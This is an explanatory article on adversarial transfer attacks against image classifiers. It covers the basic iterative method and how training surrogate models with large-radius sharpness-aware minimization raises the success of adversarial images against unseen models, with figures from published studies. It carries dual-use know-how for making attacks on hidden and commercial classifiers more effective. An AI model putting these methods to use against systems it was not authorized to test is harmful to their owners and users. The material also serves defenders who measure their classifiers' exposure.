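# Sharpness-aware minimization with a large radius for training transfer-attack surrogates

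## Transfer attacks and the models used to make them

A transfer attack fools an image classifier that the attacker cannot inspect, using images crafted on a different classifier, called the surrogate. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) found that these attacks succeed far more often when the attacker trains the surrogate with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the worst loss within a set radius of the current weights. Increasing that radius to six to eight times its usual size raised the success rate further. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, average success against ten unseen classifiers was 17.81% with ordinary training and 48.75% with large-radius SAM.

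Zhang, Hu and colleagues also arrived at SAM in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), but they started by asking which properties of a model make it a good source of such images.

### Adversarial examples and who can make them

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found that examples made against one network could also fool others. Handwritten digits altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units gave a network with layers of 100 units an error rate of 20.3%, while larger random noise caused no errors. When the two networks were swapped, the rate was only 6.6%. The choice of starting network therefore seems to have mattered, though the two sets of digits also differed a little in how much the attack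 had changed them. Some examples even fooled networks trained on entirely different images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered this transfer between networks the most intriguing thing about adversarial examples.

The surrogate model is the model the attacker uses to craft the images. The target model, sometimes called the "victim", is the unseen model the images are meant to fool. The threat model specifies what the attacker may know and do. In Gubri and colleagues' threat model, the attacker sends no queries to the target and knows neither its weights nor its architecture, but can train a surrogate on the same data as the target. This assumption is usual in this literature, though generous for a commercial system whose owner keeps the training data private. Zhang and colleagues also tested their images on three commercial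 image-recognition platforms, where an attacker cannot assume access to the training data.

Other attacks on hidden models query the target and use its scores or final labels to adjust the image. These queries may help an attacker less than one would expect. *TransferBench*, a benchmark presented at NeurIPS 2025, compared ensemble-based transfer attacks with and without refinement by queries in 17 settings and found that the queries brought little or no benefit.

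Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer chosen beforehand. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) noted that with as many classes as ImageNet has, an untargeted attack may only cause one breed of sled dog to be classified as another. They therefore also tried steering each image toward the class that the network rated least likely, which might cause a dog to be classified as an airplane. Targeted attacks usually take more work. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than one hundred transfer attacks by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), allows 300 iterations for targeted attacks and 10 for untargeted ones. Gubri and colleagues study untargeted attacks.

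### The basic iterative method

Gubri and colleagues craft nearly all their images with the basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced and which other papers call I-FGSM. It needs only the surrogate's loss, a number that measures how badly the model's prediction misses. For the usual cross-entropy loss this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class: about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The attack drives this number up:

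1. Run the current image through the surrogate and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, that is, whether the loss would rise or fall if that value went up slightly, and how fast.
3. Throw away the sizes and keep the signs. Move every pixel value by a fixed small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed further from the original than the perturbation budget allows, or that has left the valid range of pixel values. Then return to step 1.

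In symbols, with $x_0$ the original image, $y$ its correct label, $w$ the surrogate's weights, $\alpha$ the step and $\epsilon$ the budget,

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x_0,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w; x_t, y)\big)\big\}.$$

The perturbation budget is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Gubri and colleagues set it to 4/255 by default, so a value of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can end anywhere between 116 and 124. They take 50 steps of $\epsilon/10$, or 0.4 units each. A pixel that moves in the same direction at every step reaches its limit after ten steps. The remaining forty let the attack reverse direction on pixels whose gradient has switched sign as the rest of the image changed. The original 2016 version of the attack used larger steps of one unit and, for a budget of 4, took only five.

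The procedure doesn't use the target model. The attacker follows the surrogate's gradients for 50 steps and then submits the result, so any oddity in those gradients affects the image. Wang and colleagues ran BIM on a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with a budget of 16/255. The images fooled the ResNet-50 in 99.6% of cases, but they fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, in 36.5% and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, in 7.5%.

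### Measuring the transfer rate

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial images crafted on the surrogate that a target misclassifies. Gubri and colleagues start with 1,000 test images that every target classifies correctly, so that natural errors do not count as successes. They craft an adversarial version of each image and average the transfer rate over ten targets. For CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten classes, they repeat the procedure three times with a newly trained surrogate each time, to account for how much the results could vary for an attacker who trains only one model.

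Zhang and colleagues use a stricter definition. The surrogate and the target must both classify the original image correctly, and the altered image must fool both. The two definitions give almost the same number when the attack nearly always fools the surrogate, as iterative attacks tend to do.

An average transfer rate over ten targets can obscure large differences between them. Gubri and colleagues' ImageNet targets are eight convolutional networks and two vision transformers. With a ResNet-50 surrogate given standard training (ordinary stochastic gradient descent, SGD, run to the end of its schedule), the transfer rate at 4/255 is 44.5% against an independently trained ResNet-50 and 1.8% against the transformer ViT-B.

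The budget matters as much as the target:

| Target | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 44.5% | 77.5% |
| DenseNet-201 | 5.8% | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| ViT-B | 1.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% |

*Transfer rates from a ResNet-50 surrogate with standard training on ImageNet, from Gubri and colleagues.*

Many papers allow perturbations of up to 16/255, four times Gubri and colleagues' default. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) treats 16/255 as the common protocol but adds stricter ones, on the grounds that part of the measured success can come simply from distorting the image. Success rates measured at 4/255 and 16/255 are not comparable, and the number of steps and the set of targets usually differ too.

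### Weight space and image space

The loss $L(w; x, y)$ depends on the weights $w$ and the image $x$. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. Kurakin and colleagues therefore leave the weights out of their formula.

SAM and BIM work on different loss landscapes. SAM works in weight space, where each point is a complete model and the height is that model's average loss on the training data. BIM works in image space, where each point is an image and the height is one trained model's loss on that image. A model may lie in a broad, flat region of weight space, where small changes to its weights barely raise the training loss, and still react sharply to small changes in an image. Experiments are needed to determine whether flattening the loss in weight space also smooths it in image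 space. Input smoothness, meaning how little the loss gradient changes when the image changes, therefore needs its own name and measurement.

Published work does not always distinguish flatness in the model's parameters from flatness in image space. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes "flat maxima" for adversarial images as regions where small changes in the model's parameters hardly change the loss. Yet one of its main examples, reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), does not change the parameters. RAP adds the most damaging small noise to the image at each step, so that the final image lies in a flat region of image space. Gubri and colleagues correctly describe RAP as similar to SAM, but in the input space. The name SAM can also mislead. Wang and colleagues list the Common Weakness Attack, which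 attacks several models at once, as having a component called sharpness-aware minimization, but that component modifies the image during the attack and is not used to train the surrogate.

Sharpness, without further qualification, belongs to weight space. Writing $L(w)$ for the average training loss, the sharpness of a model with weights $w$ is

$$\max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+v) - L(w).$$

The sharpness of a model with weights $w$ is the highest loss among all models whose weights differ from $w$ by a vector $v$ of length at most $\rho$, minus the loss of the original model. The minimum is sharp if this difference is large and flat if it is small. Sharpness depends on the radius $\rho$, so a model can be flat within a small radius and sharp within a larger one.

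Researchers can't search such a ball exhaustively when the model has millions of weights, so they often measure curvature instead. They use the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upward most sharply. Its trace is the sum of the curvatures over all directions, so dividing it by the number of weights gives the average curvature. Gubri and colleagues computed both after every epoch (one pass through the training data) on a random thousand CIFAR-10 training images.

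At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so for small $v$ the loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}v^\top H v$, where $H$ is the Hessian. The largest rise within the ball is then about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. For a random direction of length $\rho$ in a model with $n$ weights, the average rise is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/n$. Both formulas describe the loss only close to $w$, which matters for a method whose main novelty is a large radius. Further out the loss may curve differently, and it can rise steeply even in a model with a small $\lambda_{\max}$.

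### Why the surrogate deserves attention

A company can estimate how exposed its classifier is to transfer attacks by training a surrogate, crafting adversarial images on it and counting how many the classifier gets wrong. This count is only a lower bound, because a better surrogate might have produced more errors. By Gubri and colleagues' figures, a defender who tested the ten ImageNet models with a standard ResNet-50 surrogate would report an average transfer rate of 17.81%. The same attack with the same budget achieves a rate about 31 percentage points higher when the ResNet-50 is trained differently.

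Most research has nevertheless focused on the attack algorithm and taken the surrogate as given. Wang and colleagues sort more than a hundred attacks into six classes. Five of these change how the attack computes its gradient, transform the image at each step, replace the loss, train a generator to produce the perturbations, or attack several models together. Methods in the sixth, "model-related" class mostly alter how signals flow through an already trained network, and only a minority train or fine-tune the surrogate. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), which tested 23 attacks against 11 defenses, including Google Cloud Vision, also found that the field lacked systematic comparisons.

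Part of the explanation is the computation that retraining requires. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) acknowledges that retraining the surrogate improves transfer but warns that it may make the attack much more computationally demanding. This objection is strong for someone who wants to craft one adversarial image with a downloaded model, but weaker for an attacker, or a defender running tests, who trains once and then crafts thousands of images. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding more techniques to the attack also takes computation, and does so for every image.

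There was also no agreed way to build a good surrogate. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) was an early exception. It stopped the surrogate's training before the end, and the resulting images beat the best previous attack by seven to ten percentage points. It left open which architectures and training methods would do better still. Three years later, Zhang and colleagues still saw no consensus, and they cited a large study in real-world settings that concluded that only trial and error worked.

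The 2026 review suggests that improving the surrogate, which has received less attention, can make attacks transfer much better. In Wang and colleagues' tests at 16/255, the momentum version of BIM, their usual starting point, had an average success rate of 38.3% over eight models and five defenses. A method that fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of the data reached 86.4%, the highest average among the model-related attacks. The comparison includes no surrogate trained with SAM, so we can't tell from it where the 2023 finding would rank.

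Newer work takes other approaches to choosing a surrogate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* proposes picking surrogates whose sensitive pixels form a compact set, a criterion based on the image, not on flatness in weight space. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) uses SAM to train its surrogate, but for models that process computer code. Its attacker lacks the victim's full training data and trains on public code instead, a weaker position than Gubri and colleagues assume for images.

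## How sharpness-aware minimization works and what its radius controls

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) originally proposed SAM, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, to make classifiers more accurate on new images. A large network can fit its training images in many ways, all with a loss near zero, but some of these solutions make more mistakes on new images than others. Earlier studies had linked the better solutions to flat regions of weight space, so Foret and colleagues designed SAM to seek flatness as well as low loss. Researchers still dispute whether flatness causes the gain in accuracy.

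### The objective

Standard training searches for weights $w$ with a low training loss $L(w)$. SAM searches for weights whose whole neighborhood has a low loss:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+v).$$

The neighborhood is a ball around $w$, and its radius $\rho$ is the only setting that SAM adds to ordinary training. The worst loss in the ball is $L(w)$ plus the sharpness defined in the previous section. SAM therefore minimizes the sum of loss and sharpness, plus the usual penalty on large weights, and $\rho$ sets how far from $w$ a rise in the loss still counts toward sharpness.

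Foret and colleagues motivated this objective with a theorem. Under some technical conditions, and with high probability, the loss on new data is at most the worst loss in the ball plus a term that increases with $\|w\|_2^2/\rho^2$. A larger radius raises the first part and lowers the second, so minimizing the bound requires balancing the two. The bound doesn't give a usable value for $\rho$ because the second term depends heavily on the details of the proof. Foret and colleagues replaced that term with the ordinary penalty on large weights and chose $\rho$ by trial.

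### From the objective to an algorithm

Finding the true maximum over a ball in millions of dimensions would take far too long, so SAM approximates it. Let $g = \nabla L(w)$ be the gradient with respect to the weights. For small $v$,

$$L(w+v) \approx L(w) + v^\top g.$$

The right-hand side is largest when $v$ points along the gradient and uses the full length allowed:

$$\hat v = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

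This is close to a single step of BIM, applied to the weights instead of the pixels. BIM keeps only the sign of each gradient component, while SAM rescales the whole gradient to length $\rho$. Foret and colleagues also tried using only the signs on CIFAR-10 and got lower accuracy.

The optimizer now needs the gradient of $L(w+\hat v)$. Because $\hat v$ itself depends on $w$, the chain rule produces an extra term containing the Hessian. SAM drops that term and uses the plain gradient at the perturbed weights. One training step then runs as follows:

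1. Draw a batch of training images, run it through the network and compute the gradient $g$ of its loss.
2. Move the weights uphill to $w + \rho\,g/\|g\|_2$.
3. Run the same batch through this perturbed network and compute the gradient $g'$ there.
4. Go back to the original weights $w$ and take an ordinary descent step with the new gradient, $w \leftarrow w - \eta g'$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

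Steps 1 and 3 each take a forward and a backward pass, so SAM needs about twice as much computation per step as SGD. To keep the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues let the models without SAM train for twice as many epochs in their CIFAR experiments. On ImageNet, SAM lowered a ResNet-50's error from 22.9% to 22.5% with 100 epochs of training, and from 22.3% to 20.9% with 400.

SAM can be run with less compute. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) computed the uphill step on only 20% of each batch, which worked equally well and added 20–40% to the training time instead of 100%. In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) trained normally, then switched to SAM with a larger radius than usual for roughly the last tenth of the epochs, which still clearly lowered the test error. An attacker might similarly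 take a downloaded model and continue training it with SAM, but these experiments measured accuracy, not transfer.

How much does the dropped Hessian term matter? Writing $u = g/\|g\|_2$ for the direction of the gradient and $H$ for the Hessian, it is roughly

$$\frac{\rho^2}{\|g\|_2}\,H\,(I-uu^\top)\,H\,u.$$

The second-order term that SAM usually drops from its gradient grows with the square of the radius and should matter least early in training, when gradients are large. This agrees with what Foret and colleagues saw when they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without the term. The updates pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training, then differed more as the model converged. The version without the term takes less compute and also had the lower test error, which they could not explain.

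### SAM as a penalty on the gradient

Substituting the uphill step into a Taylor expansion shows what SAM adds to the loss:

$$L(w+\rho u) \approx L(w) + \rho\,\|g\|_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\,u^\top H u.$$

If the last term is small, SAM amounts to minimizing the loss plus $\rho$ times the length of its gradient. The update leads to the same conclusion, because the gradient at the perturbed weights is about $g + \rho H u$, and $Hu$ is exactly the gradient of $\|g\|_2$. Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, base their analysis on this expansion. The correction $\rho Hu$ is large in a narrow valley, where the slope changes quickly, and small in a wide one, where SAM behaves almost like SGD.

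The approximation gets worse as the radius grows. The neglected term divided by the penalty is

$$\frac{\rho\;u^\top H u}{2\,\|g\|_2},$$

so at the same weights a radius six times as large makes the relative error six times as large. In a perfectly parabolic valley the curvature cancels, and the ratio becomes $\rho/(2d)$, where $d$ is the distance to the bottom. At a distance of 0.1, the neglected term is 25% of the penalty for $\rho = 0.05$ and 150% for $\rho = 0.3$. At the very bottom the gradient is zero, and so is the penalty, whether the minimum is sharp or flat. There, all the difference lies in the second-order term. Training on small batches softens this problem, since the gradient of one batch is rarely zero where the average gradient is.

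A single uphill step can also fall well short of the true maximum. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared one step with a 100-step search at $\rho = 0.1$. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 model and batches of 1,024 images, the longer search gave a sharpness up to ten times as high.

A more thorough search within the radius mostly doesn't improve SAM. In the multi-step version described in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), the step lengths add up to at most $\rho$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that using ten steps instead of one moved the best radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.1 to 0.05 but hardly changed the test error. Foret and colleagues measured an error of 2.77% on CIFAR-10 with both one step and five, and a small improvement from the extra steps on CIFAR-100. So one rough step with a larger radius seems to work about as well as a careful search with a smaller one. This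 also means that a model trained with $\rho = 0.3$ need not have a low loss everywhere within 0.3 of its weights.

### Two minima, one sharp and one flat

The radius can change which solution SAM favors. Suppose the loss has a flat minimum with curvature 1 and loss 0, and a sharp minimum with curvature 100 and loss −0.2 (only the difference in loss matters). Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, the loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\rho^2$ over a distance $\rho$, so the exact worst-case losses are $0.5\rho^2$ for the flat minimum and $-0.2 + 50\rho^2$ for the sharp one.

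| Radius | Worst loss, sharp minimum | Worst loss, flat minimum | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | −0.200 | 0 | sharp |
| 0.05 | −0.075 | 0.001 | sharp |
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.005 | flat |
| 0.3 | 4.300 | 0.045 | flat |

The two are equal when $49.5\rho^2 = 0.2$, or $\rho \approx 0.064$. The sharp minimum has the lower sharpness-aware loss at the usual radius of 0.05, but a much higher one at a radius of 0.3.

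SAM has a similar effect here without computing these worst-case losses. Take a single weight at distance $x$ from the bottom of a valley, and a learning rate of 0.01. The uphill step goes $\rho$ further out, the gradient there is $\lambda(x+\rho)$, and the weight then moves $0.01\lambda(x+\rho)$ downhill from its original position. In the sharp valley this move equals $x+\rho$, so the weight overshoots the bottom, lands at distance $\rho$ on the other side, and keeps hopping between the two walls. Plain gradient descent would have stopped at the bottom. In the flat valley the hops shrink until they reach only $0.005\rho$ from the bottom. With a radius of 0.05, the hops in the sharp valley reach a loss 0.125 above its floor, which is still below the floor of the flat valley, 0.2 higher. With a radius of 0.3 they would reach 4.5 above the floor, so the weight would have left any valley about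 0.2 deep well before then.

A real loss will not follow a parabola that far. Deng and Pang measured a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 291 for a ResNet-18 that they trained on CIFAR-100 with SGD. If the parabola held, moving along the corresponding eigenvector would raise the loss by 0.36 at a distance of 0.05 and by 13 at a distance of 0.3. A uniform guess among 100 classes has a cross-entropy loss of only 4.6, so the true loss probably departs from the parabola well before 0.3.

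Different minima can lie in the same basin. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion switched a trained model to SAM, the new weights stayed in the same basin as the old ones. But Gubri and colleagues cite work by Kaddour and colleagues in which different radii led to different basins. The findings are compatible if SAM has more influence over which basin training reaches when it runs from the start.

As in the example, SAM slightly raises training loss and reduces sharpness in real networks. After 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-18 had a training loss of 0.0034 with SAM and 0.0013 without it, but its test error was lower with SAM, at 3.94% compared with 4.75%. The reduction in sharpness varies a lot. Foret and colleagues measured a largest eigenvalue of about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it, on a CIFAR-10 network without batch normalization. In Deng and Pang's ResNet-18,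 SAM reduced the largest eigenvalue only from 291 to 167.

### How large a radius of 0.3 is

The radius is a length in a space with one dimension per weight. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so spreading a length of 0.3 evenly over them changes each by

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{25{,}000{,}000}} = 0.00006.$$

For a radius of 0.05, the figure is 0.00001. Changes this small mostly don't matter in a random direction, because a random vector has only a tiny part of its length along the few directions in which the loss bends sharply. The gradient tends to point toward those directions, so equally small changes along it can matter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that randomly perturbing the weights during training barely improved accuracy.

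A radius tuned on one architecture may be too small or too large for another. SAM uses one radius for all weights, and *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) points out that its measure of sharpness therefore changes when the weights are rescaled. In a network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, one can double the weights and biases of one layer and halve the weights of the next without changing any prediction. A step of 0.3 then has a different effect on the loss. Some of SAM's variants try to correct for this.

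Papers use the symbol $\rho$ for two different quantities. In Foret and colleagues' version, the uphill step always has length $\rho$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested a version that doesn't divide the gradient $g$ by its norm, so the step's length is $\rho\|g\|_2$. Their best value of $\rho$ was 0.2 with the division and 0.3 without it. That 0.3 is a multiplier on the gradient, not a distance, and its match with the 0.3 that Gubri and colleagues chose for transfer is a coincidence.

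### The batch behind the uphill step

The objective above takes one maximum over the average loss on all training images, but the algorithm takes a separate maximum for each batch. The gain in accuracy depends on this difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with batches of 128 images. They compared the standard algorithm, which uses the same batch for the uphill and downhill steps, with a version closer to the written objective, which uses different batches. Only the standard algorithm made the models substantially more accurate. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* had reported a year earlier that using a different batch for the uphill step removed all of SAM's benefit.

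Foret and colleagues found that their models became more accurate as they lowered $m$, the number of images that share one perturbation. When several processors train a model together, each can compute a perturbation from its own part of the batch, which lowers $m$ without extra computation.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two possible explanations for the benefit of small groups. The first was that a single step comes closer to the true maximum when $m$ is small. It does, but taking more steps did not improve accuracy, so this can't be the reason. The second was batch normalization, which behaves differently on small groups, but the benefit remained in networks without it. They concluded that small groups make a better objective.

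The number of images that share a perturbation, $m$, matters for reproducing a surrogate because it changes the strength of SAM at a fixed radius. The average of the groups' maximum losses is at least as large as the maximum of their average loss, since each group can have a different worst direction. A radius of 0.3 is therefore a stricter requirement with 32 images per perturbation than with 512.

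Deng and Pang derived a formula that links batch size and radius. With batch size $b$, learning rate $\eta$ and an upper bound $\Gamma$ on the average length of the gradient, they show that SAM can only remain stable at minima whose largest Hessian eigenvalue satisfies

$$\lambda_{\max} \le \sqrt[3]{\frac{b\,\Gamma}{2\rho\,\eta^2}}.$$

The limit depends on the cube root of the radius, so changing the radius has a fairly weak effect. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.3 lowers the limit by 45%, as much as dividing the batch size by six or multiplying the learning rate by about 2.4. The proof assumes a squared loss, weights already close to a minimum that fits the training data perfectly, and a network that is nearly linear around that minimum. The result is least reliable for large radii, where the near-linearity assumption is the first to fail.

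The experiments nevertheless show the trend the formula predicts. Deng and Pang trained 900 models on CIFAR-100, with 18 radii for each of 50 combinations of architecture, batch size and learning rate. In all 50, the largest eigenvalue tended to fall as the radius grew, and in 49 the correlation was statistically significant.

### Radii that work for accuracy, and radii that are too large

Foret and colleagues searched over 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, using a tenth of the CIFAR training images for validation, and recommended 0.05 as a default. The best value varied with the task:

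| Training task | Radius chosen for accuracy |
|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.02–0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02–0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05–0.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNets | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 with wrong labels added | 0.05–0.1 |

*Radii selected by Foret and colleagues.*

The largest value they tried, 0.5, was never the best. According to Gubri and colleagues, when later researchers searched for the radius that gave the best accuracy, Kaddour and colleagues tried values up to 0.2, and Zhuang and colleagues up to 0.3. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) still describes 0.02 to 0.2 as the range that often contains the best radius. A radius of 0.3 is only 1.5 times the 0.2 that suited some CIFAR models.

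The clearest failure at a large radius comes from Foret and colleagues' experiments with wrong labels. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the validation error was 15.0% without SAM, 4.6% at a radius of 0.1 and 17.6% at 0.5. With 80% wrong, a radius of 0.5 gave an error of 89.9%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. (Their table's caption calls these numbers accuracies, but they match the reported test results only as error rates.) These results show that a large radius can ruin training, but heavy label noise makes training difficult anyway, so they don't establish that 0.5 would do the same in other settings.

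A large radius can do less damage when the labels are clean. In Deng and Pang's experiments, the minima kept getting flatter as the radius grew, but accuracy could decline once the radius was too large. Across all their settings, accuracy was lowest where the formula requires the flattest minima, and the rank correlation between accuracy and the limit on curvature was about 0.9. Batch size and learning rate also varied across those settings, so the differences in accuracy can't be attributed to the radius alone. The 2025 calibration paper found a similar turning point on CIFAR-10, where the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy shrank and then widened as the radius increased from 0.02 to 0.2.

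A large radius can disturb training in at least two ways. First, the uphill step may land on or near a peak, where the gradient is zero or close to it, so the weights stall before reaching a minimum. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's convergence proof for SAM without the division by $\|g\|_2$ rules this out by capping the radius, with a lower cap when the loss is more curved. Second, training can oscillate, as in the hops between the valley walls above. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026), which recomputes the radius at every step, reports that the radius can become too large when gradients are small and make training oscillate. To prevent this, it caps the radius and fades out the perturbation at the end of training.

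Several 2026 papers conclude that no fixed radius suits all of training. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) argues that a fixed value may be too small to escape a very sharp region and needlessly large in a flat one. In Deng and Pang's variant, the radius for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 started at 0.1 and often reached 0.3 after about epoch 145. Accuracy was slightly better than with SAM at a fixed radius, so 0.3 is evidently tolerable late in training. But their rule enlarges the radius whenever the linear approximation's error has fallen since the last check, so the approximation may still have been poor at 0.3.

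Gubri and colleagues kept the large radius throughout training, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Their ResNet-18 classified 69.84% of test images correctly with standard training, 70.29% with SAM at a radius of 0.05, and 67.89% with SAM at the large radius they had tuned for transfer.

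## Transfer rates when the radius is set far above the usual value

Gubri and colleagues trained some ResNet-50 surrogates with standard training and others with large-radius SAM, then used each kind to attack the same ten targets. At a budget of 4/255, large-radius SAM raised the average transfer rate from 56.06% to 85.50% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.81% to 48.75% on ImageNet. These gains of 29 and 31 percentage points are nearly equal but probably have different sources. SAM at its usual radius of 0.05 already gives most of the gain on CIFAR-10, whereas most of the ImageNet gain seems to come from the larger radius, although the experiments lack the surrogate needed to confirm this.

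### The surrogates and their targets

Within each dataset, the surrogates had the same training settings apart from the optimizer. On CIFAR-10, training lasted 150 epochs, and the learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 50 epochs. On ImageNet, training lasted 90 epochs, and the learning rate fell every 30 epochs.

The ten CIFAR-10 targets are four residual networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and a WideResNet), two DenseNets, two VGGs, an Inception v3 and a ConvMixer. Gubri and colleagues trained them with SGD, using the same settings as for the standard surrogate. Any bias from this choice should favor the standard surrogate, since it differs from each target only in architecture and random seed. For ImageNet, they attacked PyTorch's pretrained models.

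Foret and colleagues gave the standard models extra epochs because SAM doubles the computation, but Gubri and colleagues did not. This probably did not put their baseline at a disadvantage. The transfer rate of their standard surrogate peaked just after a cut in the learning rate and then declined, so extra epochs would more likely have lowered it than raised it.

Very little of the gain is due to chance, because with 1,000 images the standard error of a transfer rate against one target is at most 1.6 points. Training runs also vary, and the paper describes three repeats on CIFAR-10 but none on ImageNet, so the 48.75% seems to come from a single trained surrogate.

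### Tuning the radius on other models

The attacker in this threat model may not query the target, so they must choose SAM's radius without it. If they trained ten surrogates with ten radii, tried them all on the target and kept the one that worked best, this would be a query attack, because they would have used the target's answers to choose the surrogate. The reported rate would also be too high, because the best of ten noisy results is usually partly luck.

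Gubri and colleagues tuned the radius against a separate set of CIFAR-10 models that they did not use for the final results. This validation set includes another ResNet-50, a ResNet-152, two smaller DenseNets, a narrower WideResNet, VGG11, VGG16, GoogLeNet and an MLP-Mixer. They also tuned on different images, taken from the training set. After choosing the radius, they trained three new surrogates for the main results, so a lucky training run during tuning could not affect those results.

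These precautions rule out tuning on the test targets. They don't show how well the chosen radius would work against an unfamiliar kind of model, since most of the validation networks are closely related to the test networks. ImageNet is a harder test because, according to the first version of the paper, Gubri and colleagues reused the radius from CIFAR-10 without further tuning. The best radius for ImageNet could be smaller or larger, so SAM might achieve more than 48.75% there.

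### How the transfer rate changes with the radius

In that first version, Gubri and colleagues reported the numbers for the whole CIFAR-10 sweep. It covers nine test targets because they had not yet added the ConvMixer.

| Radius | Validation targets | Test targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 55.59% | 56.61% |
| 0.05 (usual value) | 78.06% | 79.70% |
| 0.1 | 80.08% | 83.10% |
| 0.2 | 78.62% | 81.11% |
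| 0.3 | 81.65% | 85.36% |
| 0.4 | 81.68% | 85.88% |
| 0.5 | 81.64% | 85.14% |
| 0.6 | 77.36% | 80.38% |
| 0.7 | 76.56% | 80.90% |
| 0.8 | 59.47% | 64.23% |
| 1.0 | 58.63% | 64.39% |

*Average transfer rates from ResNet-50 surrogates on CIFAR-10, from the first version of Gubri and colleagues' paper.*

On CIFAR-10, going from standard training to a radius of 0.05 raises the transfer rate on the test targets by 23.1 points. Doubling the radius to 0.1 adds another 3.4, and the best value, 0.4, adds 2.8 more. Since 0.1 is well within the range people use for accuracy, only about a tenth of the total gain required an unusual radius.

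The dip at 0.2 gives some idea of the noise. It appears on both the validation and test targets, with different images, so it must come from the surrogate trained at that radius. An unlucky training run is the simplest explanation, since there is no obvious reason why 0.2 should be worse than both 0.1 and 0.3. If one run can be off by two or three points, the rows for 0.1 and 0.4 are not enough to establish a difference between them. The difference is more credible because 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 all beat 0.1 by at least two points on the test targets, though by only 1.6 on the validation targets.

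For the second version, Gubri and colleagues repeated the sweep with three surrogates at each radius and included several variants of SAM. Every variant transferred best at a radius above its original value.

The transfer rate is nearly flat for radii between 0.3 and 0.5, varying by less than one point. This helps an attacker who can't tune against the real target, because a radius of 0.4 leaves room for error on both sides. The rate drops to about 80% beyond 0.5, and it falls by nearly 17 points between 0.7 and 0.8. A radius of 0.8 evidently disturbs training in a way that 0.7 does not, but the table doesn't show whether the weights stall, oscillate or do something else.

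Gubri and colleagues concluded from the sweep that switching from SGD to SAM carries very little risk, because every radius they tried beat standard training. The table supports this for radii up to 0.7. At 1.0, the margin on the validation targets is only three points, about the size of the dip at 0.2, so a single run is weak evidence that such a large radius is safe.

### SAM's own contribution and the radius's

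In the second version's results, which use ten targets and new surrogates, the CIFAR-10 transfer rate is 56.06% with standard training, 77.3% with SAM at the usual radius of 0.05, and 85.50% with large-radius SAM. SAM at its usual radius accounts for 21 of the 29 points gained and the larger radius for the other eight, much the same split as in the sweep.

Gubri and colleagues had limited computing power, so on ImageNet they used SAM at its usual radius only on the smaller ResNet-18. That model's average transfer rate was 18.7%, compared with 13.3% for standard training. The large radius raised the rate further, but they show this increase in a graph without stating the number.

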